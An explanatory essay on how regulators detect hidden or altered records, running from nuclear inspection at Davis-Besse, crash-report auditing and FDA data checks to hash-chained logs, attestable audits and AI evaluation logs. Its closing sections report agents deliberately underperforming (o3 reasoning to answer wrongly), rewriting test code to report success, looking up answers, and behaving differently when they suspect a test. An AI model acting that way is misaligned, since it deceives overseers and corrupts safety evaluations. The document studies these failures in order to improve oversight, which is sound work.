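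The NRC had specialists who might have understood what the rust meant, but they had not seen it. The agency had warned plants about acid corrosion since the 1980s, and some of its staff knew of tests in which very small leaks caused rapid damage. The staff who had seen the rust did not know what it meant. The regional inspector who oversaw the company's check of the head in 2000 told investigators that he was unaware of the agency's own bulletins on the subject, and resident inspectors said they had little time to read long technical reports.

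The NRC's rules also made the signs easier to dismiss. The rules prohibited any leakage through the reactor vessel, but plants could not measure total leakage precisely enough for the NRC to enforce this. The company later calculated that the worst nozzle had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit for leaks of unknown origin. In 2000 the NRC stopped including minor issues in inspection reports, and the reports no longer mentioned the leakage. From then until the discovery, Davis-Besse received only green grades.

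Staffing was thin as well. The regional office was preoccupied with more troubled plants, and its senior engineer position for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of two periods totalling about 20 months. GAO doubted that more inspectors would necessarily have solved the problem, since those on site had not thought the signs important. The task force, though, judged the damage preventable and thought that inspections focused on the leakage might have uncovered the damage.

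### The letters that contradicted the videotape

In August 2001, after dangerous cracks had turned up in another plant's nozzles, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling in the spring. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

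FirstEnergy had argued its case in five letters and later admitted that they contained false statements. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) with the company sets out the facts. One letter said that staff had inspected the entire vessel head in 1996. The engineer who approved that letter had videotaped the inspection, and the tape showed that the camera could not reach the whole head. Another letter implied that staff had fully cleaned the head in 2000, although the engineer who inspected it that year knew that a lot of acid remained.

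The NRC had the legal power to demand the tape and check the letter against it. The photographs from 2000 would also have given its headquarters a reason to doubt the claim about cleaning. An on-site inspector therefore does little to protect officials elsewhere in the agency from a false account unless they ask him about it or he knows what the company has told them.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine to date, partly for deliberately providing inaccurate information (NRC (2006)). The company also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), this penalty reflected the revenue the company gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor with making false statements, and accused the two employees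 of giving the NRC photographs with misleading captions. Together, the two payments were about 5% of the $640 million that the two-year shutdown cost the company.

The NRC acknowledged its own part. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, a memo to the agency's chairman (Bell, 2004), notes that a senior NRC official had said the agency's work during the 2000 shutdown showed an "institutional failure". According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. The agency trained its inspectors in acid corrosion and required more thorough examinations of vessel heads. GAO objected that these changes dealt with the last accident, and that the NRC had no plans to get better at spotting other early signs of trouble. The NRC disagreed that it needed to do more.

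### When inspectors come to trust the plant

Congress worried from the start that inspectors who saw the same people every day would lose their objectivity. Regulators call this capture, and it can happen without a bribe if an inspector comes to see problems as the plant's managers do.

The NRC adopted several safeguards. Resident inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. They must disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities with employees. In 1980 the rules also barred them from sharing a car to work with plant staff. A second resident gives them a colleague to talk to who doesn't work for the company. Regional specialists visit, and supervisors phone almost daily. Greher and colleagues report that supervisors listened for phrases such as "my licensee". A team that answered to headquarters also repeated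 some inspections with larger samples to see whether it reached the same conclusions.

It is hard to tell how well these safeguards work. Most NRC staff interviewed for the 1980 report saw no loss of objectivity, but a few suspected that residents cited plants for fewer violations than regional inspectors did. Fewer citations could mean that a resident has become too friendly with plant staff, or that the plant fixes problems sooner because the resident is there.

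Rotation also sacrifices a resident inspector's main advantage, which is detailed knowledge of one plant. In 1980 the NRC needed 18 to 24 months to train most new inspectors for a senior post, and residents lost an average of $5,000 when they moved.

Davis-Besse only partly fits the theory of capture. The resident inspectors trusted FirstEnergy to clean the head. But regional officials, who did not work beside the plant's staff, also considered the company a good performer, so they gave it less attention. A new inspector rotated in would have helped only if he knew what rust-coloured acid meant. A visit from a corrosion specialist would probably have helped more.

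### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Banking has a similar system. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly risk figures. Some supervisors, such as the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, tend to station staff in the banks, but British regulators usually don't because they can do nearly all the work remotely.

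Examiners already had the important facts about Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, so more access would have made little difference. They had documented many of its problems. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. Examiners had criticised how the bank managed its cash and its exposure to rising interest rates. But the review concluded that they had underestimated how serious the weaknesses were and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. They were still preparing to downgrade one of its ratings when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

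### The inspection cuts of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reorganise and to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. By March 2026 the agency was close to final plans for cutting safety and security inspections, as Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, reported. CNN's Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency...*, gave figures from an internal document. The proposal would cut total inspection hours by 40%, with these reductions by type:

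- emergency preparedness, 56%;
- security, 48%;
- radiation protection, 38%;
- reactor safety, 30%.

Officials said the cuts would not affect resident inspectors. The commissioners still had to vote on the proposal when Nilsen wrote, and it is unclear whether they have adopted it since.

The NRC argues that plants have become safer and that many inspections now find little. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of its reactor office, told staff that the security, radiation and emergency programmes were mature and "don't yield a lot of findings". A spokesman said annual inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours since 2018 while performance had steadily improved. If that figure is per plant, the proposal would cut about 760 hours a year. The NRC could add hours again if a plant's performance declined.

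An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors still find significant problems that the plants have missed, but didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where the authorities had largely let the operator of the Fukushima plant police itself before the 2011 disaster. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to cuts in principle but wanted the agency to evaluate their effects carefully.

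A low number of findings is a reasonable argument for inspecting less only if inspectors would have noticed any problems. Davis-Besse received only green grades while its reactor head was corroding. In 2000 the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled acid corrosion, because its staff had rarely found time to use it. Even if the agency keeps its resident inspectors, cutting visiting specialists may cause it to miss problems, because residents see the plant every day but sometimes need specialists to interpret what they see.

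### What would a resident inspector do at an AI company?

People often mention the NRC's resident inspectors as a model for AI oversight, but few have worked out the details. The LessWrong essay is one of the fuller proposals. It builds on Peter Wills's 2025 paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, which proposes letting supervisors delay, modify or reverse the release of an advanced model.

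The essay calls for a permanent team for each leading company, with broad rights to see internal information, question staff and attend meetings. The team would usually begin by examining how the company manages risk, then look deeper if something seemed wrong, for instance by trying to repeat a surprising test result. The author doubts that supervisors need desks at the company, because AI work, like banking, happens mostly on computers. But close study of a model's internal workings should take place on the company's premises, so that no copy of the model leaves the building.

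AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a more intrusive arrangement, in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside leading AI companies to verify an agreement to slow AI development. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not alter, corporate communications, work logs, code and data on the use of computing power.

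Neither proposal amounts to a daily routine, but the nuclear programme suggests what one might include.

| At a nuclear plant | A possible equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Watching a safety test from start to finish | Watching an evaluation, including the runs that staff discard |
| Reading the plant's fault list | Reading internal tickets about failures and misuse |
| Visiting unannounced at night or at weekends | Checking without warning which unreleased models staff are using, and with what permissions |
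| Comparing reported indicators with the logbook | Comparing published scores with the evaluation logs |
| Listening to employees' safety concerns | The same |

The best argument for permanent inspectors is that some risks arise between product launches. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and a regulator who examines only finished products would miss that period. Permanent inspectors could also ask questions the company hadn't prepared for, which would make it harder to satisfy the rules on paper while ignoring their purpose. The essay counts three to six American companies at the forefront of AI. Supervising them with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would take between 45 and 120 people, fewer than the NRC's resident inspectors.

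Finding those people could be difficult. AI companies can offer a supervisor a much better-paid job, which gives him a reason not to annoy them. Wills suggests making supervisors wait several years before joining a company they have supervised, rotating them at least every five years, and running reviews that compare several companies on one question. But long waiting periods may discourage good candidates. Training is another problem, because much of what an inspector learned in an 18-month course would be out of date by the end of it.

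Inspectors at AI companies would also have less to measure against. The NRC's leakage limit was a poor guide at Davis-Besse, but inspectors could at least check whether a plant had exceeded it. Researchers have no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. The essay argues that this strengthens the case for supervisors who can use their judgement, since nobody can yet write good detailed rules. It also makes capture more likely, because an inspector without an external standard may adopt the company's.

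Besides the risk of leaks, inspections raise a problem of secrecy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that examining an AI company, unlike examining a stockbroker, could produce findings that are sensitive for national security. The regulator might then be unable to publish them, and outsiders would have trouble judging whether it had become too lenient.

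Some writers prefer to rely less on government inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want a market of private auditors, partly so that the system doesn't depend entirely on the state's technical expertise. But private auditors may not be independent if the companies they check are paying them. AMC Insights (2026) draws on the history of arms control, in which international bodies have relied heavily on cameras, seals and sensors. It recommends continuous monitoring of computing power as the main check on AI, with on-site inspections as a backup. Such monitoring could reveal that a company was training a large model, but probably not that its staff had ignored a worrying test result.

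An inspector could find that result in the company's files if someone had recorded it. At Davis-Besse, staff did not always enter faults in the corrective action file, because whoever reported a problem often also had to solve it. Engineers rushing to release a model at an AI company might avoid filing a ticket for the same reason. They could also discuss the problem in person, which would leave no messages for an inspector to read.

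## How can a regulator tell that records are missing or altered?

An inspector can read only the records that staff made and kept. A filing system doesn't show when a report is missing, and a carefully altered log looks like an unaltered one. To find missing or altered records, a regulator has to compare the company's files with something the company doesn't control, such as a police database or a random draw. Even that may fail if a machine behaved differently while someone was measuring it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

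### Matching the reports against police files

Suppose a robotaxi company reports 80 crashes in one city in a year. The police have files on 50 crashes involving its cars, and 40 of these match the company's reports. The regulator can start by asking about the other ten, each of which has a date, a place and probably a witness.

The two lists also allow an estimate of how many crashes are on neither. The company reported 40 of the 50 crashes that the police knew about, or 80%. If it reported the same share of all its crashes, its 80 reports are 80% of the total, and the total is 100:

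80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

Together the lists contain 90 different crashes (80 + 50 − 40), so about ten are on neither.

The method is called capture-recapture because biologists devised it to count animals. In *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022) tested it on deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. Norwegian employers must report such deaths to the Labour Inspection Authority, which had 171 on file. The national register of causes of death had 141, and 98 were in both, so the formula gives an estimated total of 171 × 141 ÷ 98 = 246. The researchers then added the files of the state compensation scheme and the private insurers. The four sources together also contained 246 deaths, 30% of which the authority had missed.

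The exact match was partly luck, because the estimate rose to 265 when the researchers used the compensation scheme's list instead of the death register. But either estimate would have been enough for the authority to see that its own count was far too low.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a crash in the police files is as likely as any other to be in the company's reports. Severe crashes can break this assumption. Suppose 100 crashes happened, 20 of them severe. The police recorded all 20 severe crashes and 30 of the 80 minor ones. The impact destroyed the telemetry unit in 12 of the severe crashes, so the company recorded only the other eight, along with 72 of the minor ones. The lists still contain 50 and 80 crashes, but now only 35 are on both: eight severe and 27 minor. The formula then gives an estimate of about 114 crashes, so the regulator would search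 for 14 that never happened.

The error can also go the other way. In each row of this table, 100 crashes happened, the company listed 80 and the police listed 50.

| Situation | Crashes on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 40 | 100 |
| Severe crashes destroy the telemetry unit, and the police attend all of them | 35 | 114 |
| Severe crashes alert both the company and the police | 45 | 89 |
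| The company knows of every crash and hides 20 that the police don't know about | 50 | 80 |

Real telemetry can produce both kinds of error. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, and police are also likely to attend these crashes. But a car could send nothing if it had no mobile signal or the crash had damaged its antenna.

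A regulator can reduce the error by making separate estimates for severe and minor crashes and adding them up. In the example with the destroyed telemetry units, this gives the correct totals of 20 severe crashes and 80 minor ones. Severity makes a large difference in practice. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries...*, compared a Swedish national register, to which employers must report, with the records of an insurer to which workers report directly. They estimated that 18% of injuries for which workers sought no hospital or specialist care were missing from both lists, compared with 3% of injuries that put someone in hospital.

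Separate estimates don't help in the last row of the table. Every crash in the police files is also in the company's reports, so the formula gives an estimate of zero missing crashes. A robotaxi company could produce this result quite easily by hiding only crashes the police didn't attend, since its cameras would show whether they had come. Two-list estimates are therefore poor at detecting selective hiding, though they measure careless omissions well. A third list helps, particularly one the company can't predict, such as hospital admissions.

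Police files also have large gaps. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash narratives, cites French research that traced 59,714 casualties and estimated that the police had recorded 37.7% of them. The formula still works if the gaps are random, but under-reporting tends to be worst for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Insurance files have gaps too. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study of six US states in which almost 340,000 workplace injuries were missing from official statistics, over 180,000 from compensation claims, and about 69,000 from both.

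Clerical mistakes can also distort the estimate. If the regulator misses five of the 40 matches, perhaps because the police wrote down the wrong street, the estimate rises from 100 to 114 even though no one hid anything. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that several reports under the Standing General Order may describe the same crash, which also makes crashes harder to count. Gjertsen and colleagues could match deaths by each Norwegian's 11-digit identity number. The nearest equivalent for cars is the vehicle identification number, which only NHTSA has in full.

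### Drawing a random sample

Police files don't include incidents that the police never hear about, such as a robotaxi braking for no reason on an empty road. To check for these, the regulator can sample the company's raw records and see whether each incident in the sample also appears in the company's reports.

Suppose the raw records contain 1,000 reportable incidents and the company left 20 out of its reports. The regulator picks 100 incidents at random. The chance that the first pick is not one of the 20 omitted incidents is 980 in 1,000, the chance for the next is 979 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all 100 fractions gives about 12%, so the regulator has an 88% chance of finding at least one omission. With a sample of 50 the chance is about 65%, and with 200 it is 99%.

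Sampling is much worse at finding rare omissions. If the company left out only two incidents, a sample of 100 has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The regulator can improve its chances by checking every incident of the kind that concerns it most, such as those with an injury, and sampling the rest.

A sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many reports are missing. If two of the 100 incidents were unreported, the best estimate for the whole set is 20, but the true number could plausibly be anything from a few to about 70. This result would justify a full search, but perhaps not a fine for 20 missing reports.

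The calculation works only if the regulator draws the sample from the raw records. If it samples from the company's list of reported incidents, it cannot find an unreported one. The raw records might be every hard-braking alert, every repair invoice or every call to a remote operator. They will be more numerous than the listed crashes and mostly irrelevant, which makes checking slower but also makes it harder for the company to remove every trace of an incident.

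NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot shows that even a large review of crash files can leave some cases unresolved. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Its staff assessed 446 of them in detail, using video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. NHTSA cleared Autopilot in about a quarter of the 956, because another vehicle was at fault in 165 and Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash in 81. It couldn't reach a conclusion in another 131.

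The other 510 crashes came from Tesla's own reports under the Standing General Order, and NHTSA had video and logs for only some of them. By reading these files, its staff could not have found a crash that Tesla had failed to report. This was a reasonable way to work, because NHTSA was looking for a defect, not auditing Tesla's reporting. It did find crashes with Autopilot engaged that the cars' telemetry had missed, but only by using other sources.

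Reviewers can also miss omissions in the files they check. If they recognise only half of them, the 88% chance in the example falls to roughly 65%. A company that learns which 100 files the regulator has chosen, and has a month to deliver them, can clean up those 100 and ignore the other 900. It is safer for the regulator to copy the whole set before picking the sample.

### Recorders whose contents the law fixes

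Sampling depends on what the company decided to record. For some machines, the law specifies what must be recorded, so an investigator knows which measurements should exist and can ask why one is missing.

In ordinary cars, this machine is the event data recorder. US rules specify the measurements it must store, their format, and what it must survive. NHTSA used data from these recorders and Tesla's logs to work out how drivers responded in 135 of the Autopilot crashes. In 82% of these, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

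The rule in force since 2006 requires five seconds of data from before a crash, with two readings a second. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 44 feet between readings. NHTSA later found that five seconds was often too short to capture what mattered when a car crashed at an intersection or left the road. In December 2024, NHTSA raised the requirement to 20 seconds with ten readings a second. That gives about 200 readings instead of ten, and a car at the same speed travels less than 9 feet between them.

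Carmakers objected that this needed bigger memory chips and more backup power. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule published in May, kept the requirement but delayed it. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from September 2028, half from September 2029, three quarters from September 2030 and all from September 2031. NHTSA expects the delay to save the industry $36 million to $90 million.

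The American rule sets standards for any recorder a car has but doesn't require the car to have one. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told NHTSA that more than 99% of vehicles already have one, so the omission hardly matters today. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that the original deadline might have led manufacturers to disable recorders, which the rule would have allowed.

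Recorders can also fail during a crash or not save any data from it. They hold the most recent seconds of data in temporary memory and need reserve power to save it if the impact cuts the electricity. They save data only if the impact is hard enough or a device such as an air bag fires, so the 7-mile-an-hour contact with the cyclist in the invented crash might not have been saved. A group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also warned NHTSA that someone with access to the car's diagnostic port could delete the data, and proposed locking it with encrypted digital keys.

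These recorders don't store how the driving software interpreted its surroundings, which is the important information for a robotaxi. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which go further. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving, so that safety-relevant data "is recorded and available for oversight". The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

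The rules come in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The United States has joined only the agreement behind No. 26, so No. 185 doesn't bind it, and it can decide whether to adopt No. 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, an amendment to the draft required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. The forum changed the recording specifications again before it adopted the regulation.

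Video would be much better than a column of speeds, but any fixed window can end too early. Cruise's clip for the San Francisco police was also 14 seconds long, and it ended before the dragging. The list of events that trigger a recording matters just as much. The separate UN rule on recorders in ordinary cars seems to have gaps in its list, because GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a 2026 proposal to extend the rule's data to collisions with vulnerable road users.

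### Redoing the company's analysis

A company can give a regulator complete data and still draw a misleading conclusion from it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, checks for this by repeating the analysis. Companies send it the data for each patient in a trial, including treatments, measurements, side effects and the date anyone dropped out. FDA statisticians rerun the company's calculations and then try others, such as including patients the company had excluded.

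In 2000, for example, a medical journal published a trial in which the arthritis drug Celebrex seemed to cause fewer serious stomach problems than older painkillers over six months. The FDA had data from the full trial, which ran longer and showed that the advantage had largely disappeared. The agency kept the ulcer warning on the drug's label. Nobody had falsified the six-month figures, so the journal's readers could not have discovered the problem from the article.

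Sometimes the published numbers are enough to reveal a problem. In January 2026 the journal PLOS One retracted a study that had used police and hospital lists to estimate road deaths and injuries in Ethiopia. According to *Retraction* (2026), the study's estimates could not be reproduced from its own counts. The Swedish study of workplace injuries has a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. Kreshpaj and colleagues report 70,063 injuries on one list, 44,075 on the other and 31,189 on both. From these counts, the formula gives about 16,060 injuries on neither list, but they report 13,522.

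Rerunning an analysis can't reveal invented data, because the data produce the same answer every time. The FDA therefore also sends inspectors to clinics to compare the submitted data with patients' charts and laboratory printouts. Its rules on electronic records require an audit trail, a time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted each entry, with the old values still readable. The audit trail should show if a clinic changed 30 blood-pressure readings the night before it sent in its results, but it won't show if a nurse made up a reading when she first typed it in.

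FDA inspectors discovered that a doctor had invented patients in a trial of Ketek, an antibiotic made by Aventis. The FDA had asked for a large safety study because it was worried about liver damage, and the company paid more than 1,800 doctors to enrol over 24,000 patients. David Ross, who had reviewed the drug's safety for the FDA, described the inspections in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007). The agency inspected the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, over 400, and found that she had fabricated some of them. She was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Inspectors found serious violations at nine other sites with high enrolment, and the FDA referred four of the ten for criminal investigation.

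They had chosen the sites well, since ten inspections covering only about half a percent of the doctors found the problems. But the agency handled the discovery badly. In January 2003 it presented the study to its outside advisers without telling them about the problems, because a criminal investigation was under way. The advisers recommended approval. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on safety reports from other countries. In 2007, after reports of liver failure, it withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

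The FDA can do all this because it can refuse to approve a drug until it receives the data. It has also spent decades standardising the format of trial data. NHTSA has neither advantage. When Tesla's second search for Smart Summon damage reports found 49, after the first had found 93, the natural check would have been to rerun both searches, but NHTSA would have needed a copy of the files and software that could read them.

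### Making later changes visible

An audit trail is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the computer it runs on. Cryptography can reveal changes even when the company itself controls that computer. The basic tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file. The common formula SHA-256 produces a 64-character string whether the file is one line of text or a day of video. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

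The log from the invented robotaxi crash shows how this could work:

1. The car writes its first entry, "21:00:03 cyclist", and calculates the hash.
2. It writes the next entry, "21:00:04 unknown object", and hashes this together with the hash of the first.
3. It continues in the same way, so that each hash depends on every entry before it.
4. At midnight the company sends the last hash to the regulator, which stores it with the date and time.

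If an employee later changes "unknown object" to "cyclist", the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. If the regulator asks for the log a year later and recalculates the chain, the last hash won't match the one it received.

Without the midnight message, the company could edit an entry, recalculate the whole chain and present a log that looked intact. The message costs almost nothing to send, and it doesn't reveal the log, so the usual objections about trade secrets don't apply. If an entry is so short that someone could guess it and test the guess, the company can add random characters before hashing. A regulator that might itself come under suspicion could publish the hashes so that anyone could keep a copy.

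A matching hash proves that a log has not changed since the company sent the hash, but not that the log was true or complete at that time. At Davis-Besse, a hash would still have matched the false record that staff had cleaned the reactor head. A company could also edit entries before sending the hash, keep a second log that it never mentions, or switch the recorder off. If it deletes the log, the hash proves that the log existed but can't be used to recover it.

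In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose signed records of the work that AI agents do on software. Each record would list the model, the tools it used and the person responsible, and would include hashes of the full session logs. They write that a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. It also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record. To discourage deletion, they propose that a company's systems refuse to release any software that arrives without a record. They describe a design and don't report results from using it.

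A regulator could apply that idea by requiring licensees to number every crash or test in an unbroken sequence. A deleted entry would then leave a gap that the licensee would have to explain.

### Tests that neither side can see inside

Hashes protect the record of an AI evaluation after it exists, but a developer could run the test on a different model or change the score before hashing the record. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it or interfere with it.

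The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test. The enclave then starts from published software, and its chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly what is running. The chip signs with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. It then signs a second statement, which ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test software and the test questions, and publishes that statement in a public log.

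Anyone can then confirm that a model with this hash got this score on this test. The developer can't have invented the score or prepared for questions it never saw, and the auditor can't have copied the model. The same hash can later show whether a company is running the tested model.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tried it on Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It worked, but handled only 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for a version of the model running on a graphics processor in the ordinary way. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. The paper's headline ratio is 21.7, but that matches its price for the type of processor used for the enclave, run without one. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit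 it in the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, and the researchers attribute part of that difference to the compression.

Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues think these could reduce the overhead to about five times. That might be acceptable for an important safety test. A harder problem is that everyone has to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on chips from several makers would make a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, since breaking one enclave would be enough to expose the model.

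Whether current chips are secure enough depends on who might attack them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how rival governments could check each other's AI projects, and warns that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. A domestic regulator checking a company faces a weaker opponent. The paper also discusses a method closer to the FDA's, in which an inspector checks what a data centre has been doing by rerunning part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

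### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Attestation would not have caught Volkswagen, because the laboratory readings were accurate. Its diesel cars passed the official American emissions test because they were programmed to recognise it. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is driving on rollers. It turned the emission controls up during the test and down again on the road. A regulator could have matched the readings against its own laboratory's results, recalculated them and stored their hashes without finding a discrepancy.

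The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, did not suspect this when it commissioned road tests from West Virginia University. It expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) described the tests in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They connected portable measuring equipment to the exhaust pipes of three cars, later identified as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They drove the cars on five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and hills, and also drove the Passat nearly 2,500 miles from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

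The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams a mile. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. When a California state laboratory put the same two Volkswagens through the official test on rollers, both met the limit. The BMW generally met it on the road as well, except on the hilly route. This showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in normal driving.

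Three cars were too few to estimate a whole fleet's emissions, but the gap between road and laboratory results was large enough to show that something was wrong. The study couldn't show why, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 the company began a recall that it said would fix the fault.

California's regulators then tested the repaired cars, and emissions on the road were still too high. They went back to the laboratory and ran their own test, repeatedly running one phase of the official cycle. Emissions started low and rose as the test went on. Volkswagen had no good explanation, and the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without one. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed the software.

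The EPA said about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The charges included obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents once they expected an investigation.

AI models may present the same difficulty even if no one programmed them to cheat. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model hiding a tendency during a test leaves the same record as one that never had it. They want auditors to examine models' internal workings as well as their answers, but accept that the methods for doing so are immature.

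The EPA responded by making its car tests less predictable. A week after it accused Volkswagen, it told all manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet on the road, but didn't say what those tests would be.

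## Which records would an AI regulator need, and what could each one prove?

A regulator would want a company's evaluation logs, incident records and checkpoints. Evaluation logs show how the company got its results. They might also show that a model suspected it was being tested, since models sometimes write this in their reasoning. The published score won't reveal that suspicion. Volkswagen's laboratory readings, by comparison, held no sign that the cars had recognised the test. Incident records are the company's internal files on failures and misuse, and they show what went wrong and when staff found out. Checkpoints are stored copies of a model's parameters, which an outsider can use to repeat the company's tests or run harder ones.

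### What a complete evaluation log holds

Suppose a company reports that its new model completed only 12 of 100 hacking exercises and is therefore safe to release. To check this, a regulator needs to know what the model had to work with, what it did and how the company graded it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into three matching parts, called inputs, execution and outputs, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The inputs are the task, the tools, the limits on time and cost, and any standing instructions. The execution is every step the model took, with its reasoning, its commands to other software and the responses. The outputs are the final answer and the grading, including the grader's rules and decision.

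Kirgis and colleagues also collected errors that researchers had found by reading logs.

| What the log may show | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacked a tool or couldn't work it | Too low | Tool errors accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests |
| The grader marked good work as wrong | Too low | A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one set of tasks by 16% |
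| The model refused the task | Too low | Testers counted refusals as failures |
| The model failed on purpose | Too low | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well |
| The model looked up the answers | Too high | Agents found solutions to hacking exercises in blog posts |
| The model tampered with the grading | Too high | Agents rewrote the test code so that it reported success |

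A company selling a product wants high scores, but one that has promised not to release a model with dangerous hacking skills wants a low hacking score. A safety regulator should therefore look hardest for errors that push scores down. Weak prompting is the easiest such error to make, deliberately or not. Research cited by Kirgis and colleagues found that hacking agents keep improving as testers let them process more text, so a company could also get a low score by limiting that text, and the log would show the limit. Honest mistakes can matter as much. When Kirgis and colleagues re-examined a test of airline customer service, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had made leading agents look nearly 50% less reliable than they were.

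A complete log also lets a regulator detect changed scoring. It contains the model's answers, so the regulator can grade them again under the original rules without running the model. Dropped runs are harder to find. A regulator would notice if six of the 100 exercises were missing, but couldn't tell from the log that the company had deleted an earlier attempt at all 100. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the work a company declares with the computing power it used. This could expose a large unlisted training run, though probably not a few hours of unlisted testing.

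### When the model suspects a test

*SayDo* (2026) tested how safely leading models control robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks that needed a single response, and in 6% of those where the model acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others.

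If the model's suspicion that it was being tested caused the difference, tests of this kind make it look safer than it would be in use. But the model may also be more likely to suspect a test when a task is blatantly dangerous, and it might refuse such tasks anyway. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution, either. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing was perhaps the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, but guessed that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

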